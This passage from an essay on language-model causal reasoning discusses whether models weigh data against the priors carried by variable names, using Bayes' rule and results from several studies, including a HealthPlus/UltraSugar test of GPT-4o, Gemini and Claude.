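Someone could object that recall should not count against a model, since people also use outside knowledge to answer causal questions. The hospital director needed it to choose between the two stories about severity, and an economist studying minimum wages should use what is already known about them. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that models can acquire useful causal expectations from scientific text.

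This objection is right, and Zečević and colleagues partly concede it in their causal parrots argument. They count a model as causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact about an intervention, wherever that fact came from. But they deny that reading such a fact amounts to understanding it. On this view, GPT-4's answer about the spine without the data was a good use of medical knowledge.

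Knowledge becomes a problem when it doesn't give way to evidence. Bayes' rule describes how the two should combine:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how much better the evidence fits one answer than the other

Suppose that a drink's name suggests 9 to 1 odds that it is harmful, and that each new batch of data is three times as likely if the drink is beneficial as if it is harmful. The odds are even after two batches, and 9 to 1 that the drink is beneficial after four. It is reasonable for a model to start with a strong belief if its answers shift at about this rate, but a model that still answers "harmful" after ten batches is ignoring the evidence.

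To show whether a model uses the evidence or recalls known causes, a test has to change the evidence while keeping the names the same. Kıcıman's 97% can't show this because there was no evidence to ignore, and the drop on CausalProbe can't show it either. Withholding QRData's files shows that GPT-4 used the data badly, not that it ignored them. Using random names tests whether a model can reason without familiar facts, but not what it does when those facts conflict with the evidence.

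*Ice Cream Doesn’t Cause Drowning* includes a small test that does make this comparison. The researchers simulated data on a drink and people's health, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. In one version the drink was beneficial and in the other it was harmful. They called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", and the name had no influence on anyone's health. The models concluded:

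| Name | True effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini answered according to the name every time, whatever the data showed. Claude's answer depended on neither the name nor the data. Each model was right in two of the four cases. If the test had used only the two cases where the name matched the data, GPT-4o and Gemini would have had perfect scores. The test used one made-up scenario and older models, so it shows that the failure happens but not how common it is.

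*Variable names provide priors* (2026) measured the balance more finely by varying the number of examples that contradicted what the variable names suggested. The task was to predict numbers, not to identify causes. With meaningful names, the models' predictions began close to what the names implied and moved towards the examples as more were added. Four of the five models behaved roughly as Bayes' rule requires. But the names mattered far more in some tasks than in others. On a question about soil strength, the predictions still followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

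A model may also encode the evidence internally and still answer wrongly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examined models' internal states when the prompt contradicted common sense. A simple readout of those states still matched the answer that the evidence supported, while the model's yes-or-no answer was weak or misleading. The direction that the researchers read out could not be used to flip the final answer, so it is unclear how much the model uses this information. But the result suggests that some models fail to use evidence that they have encoded.
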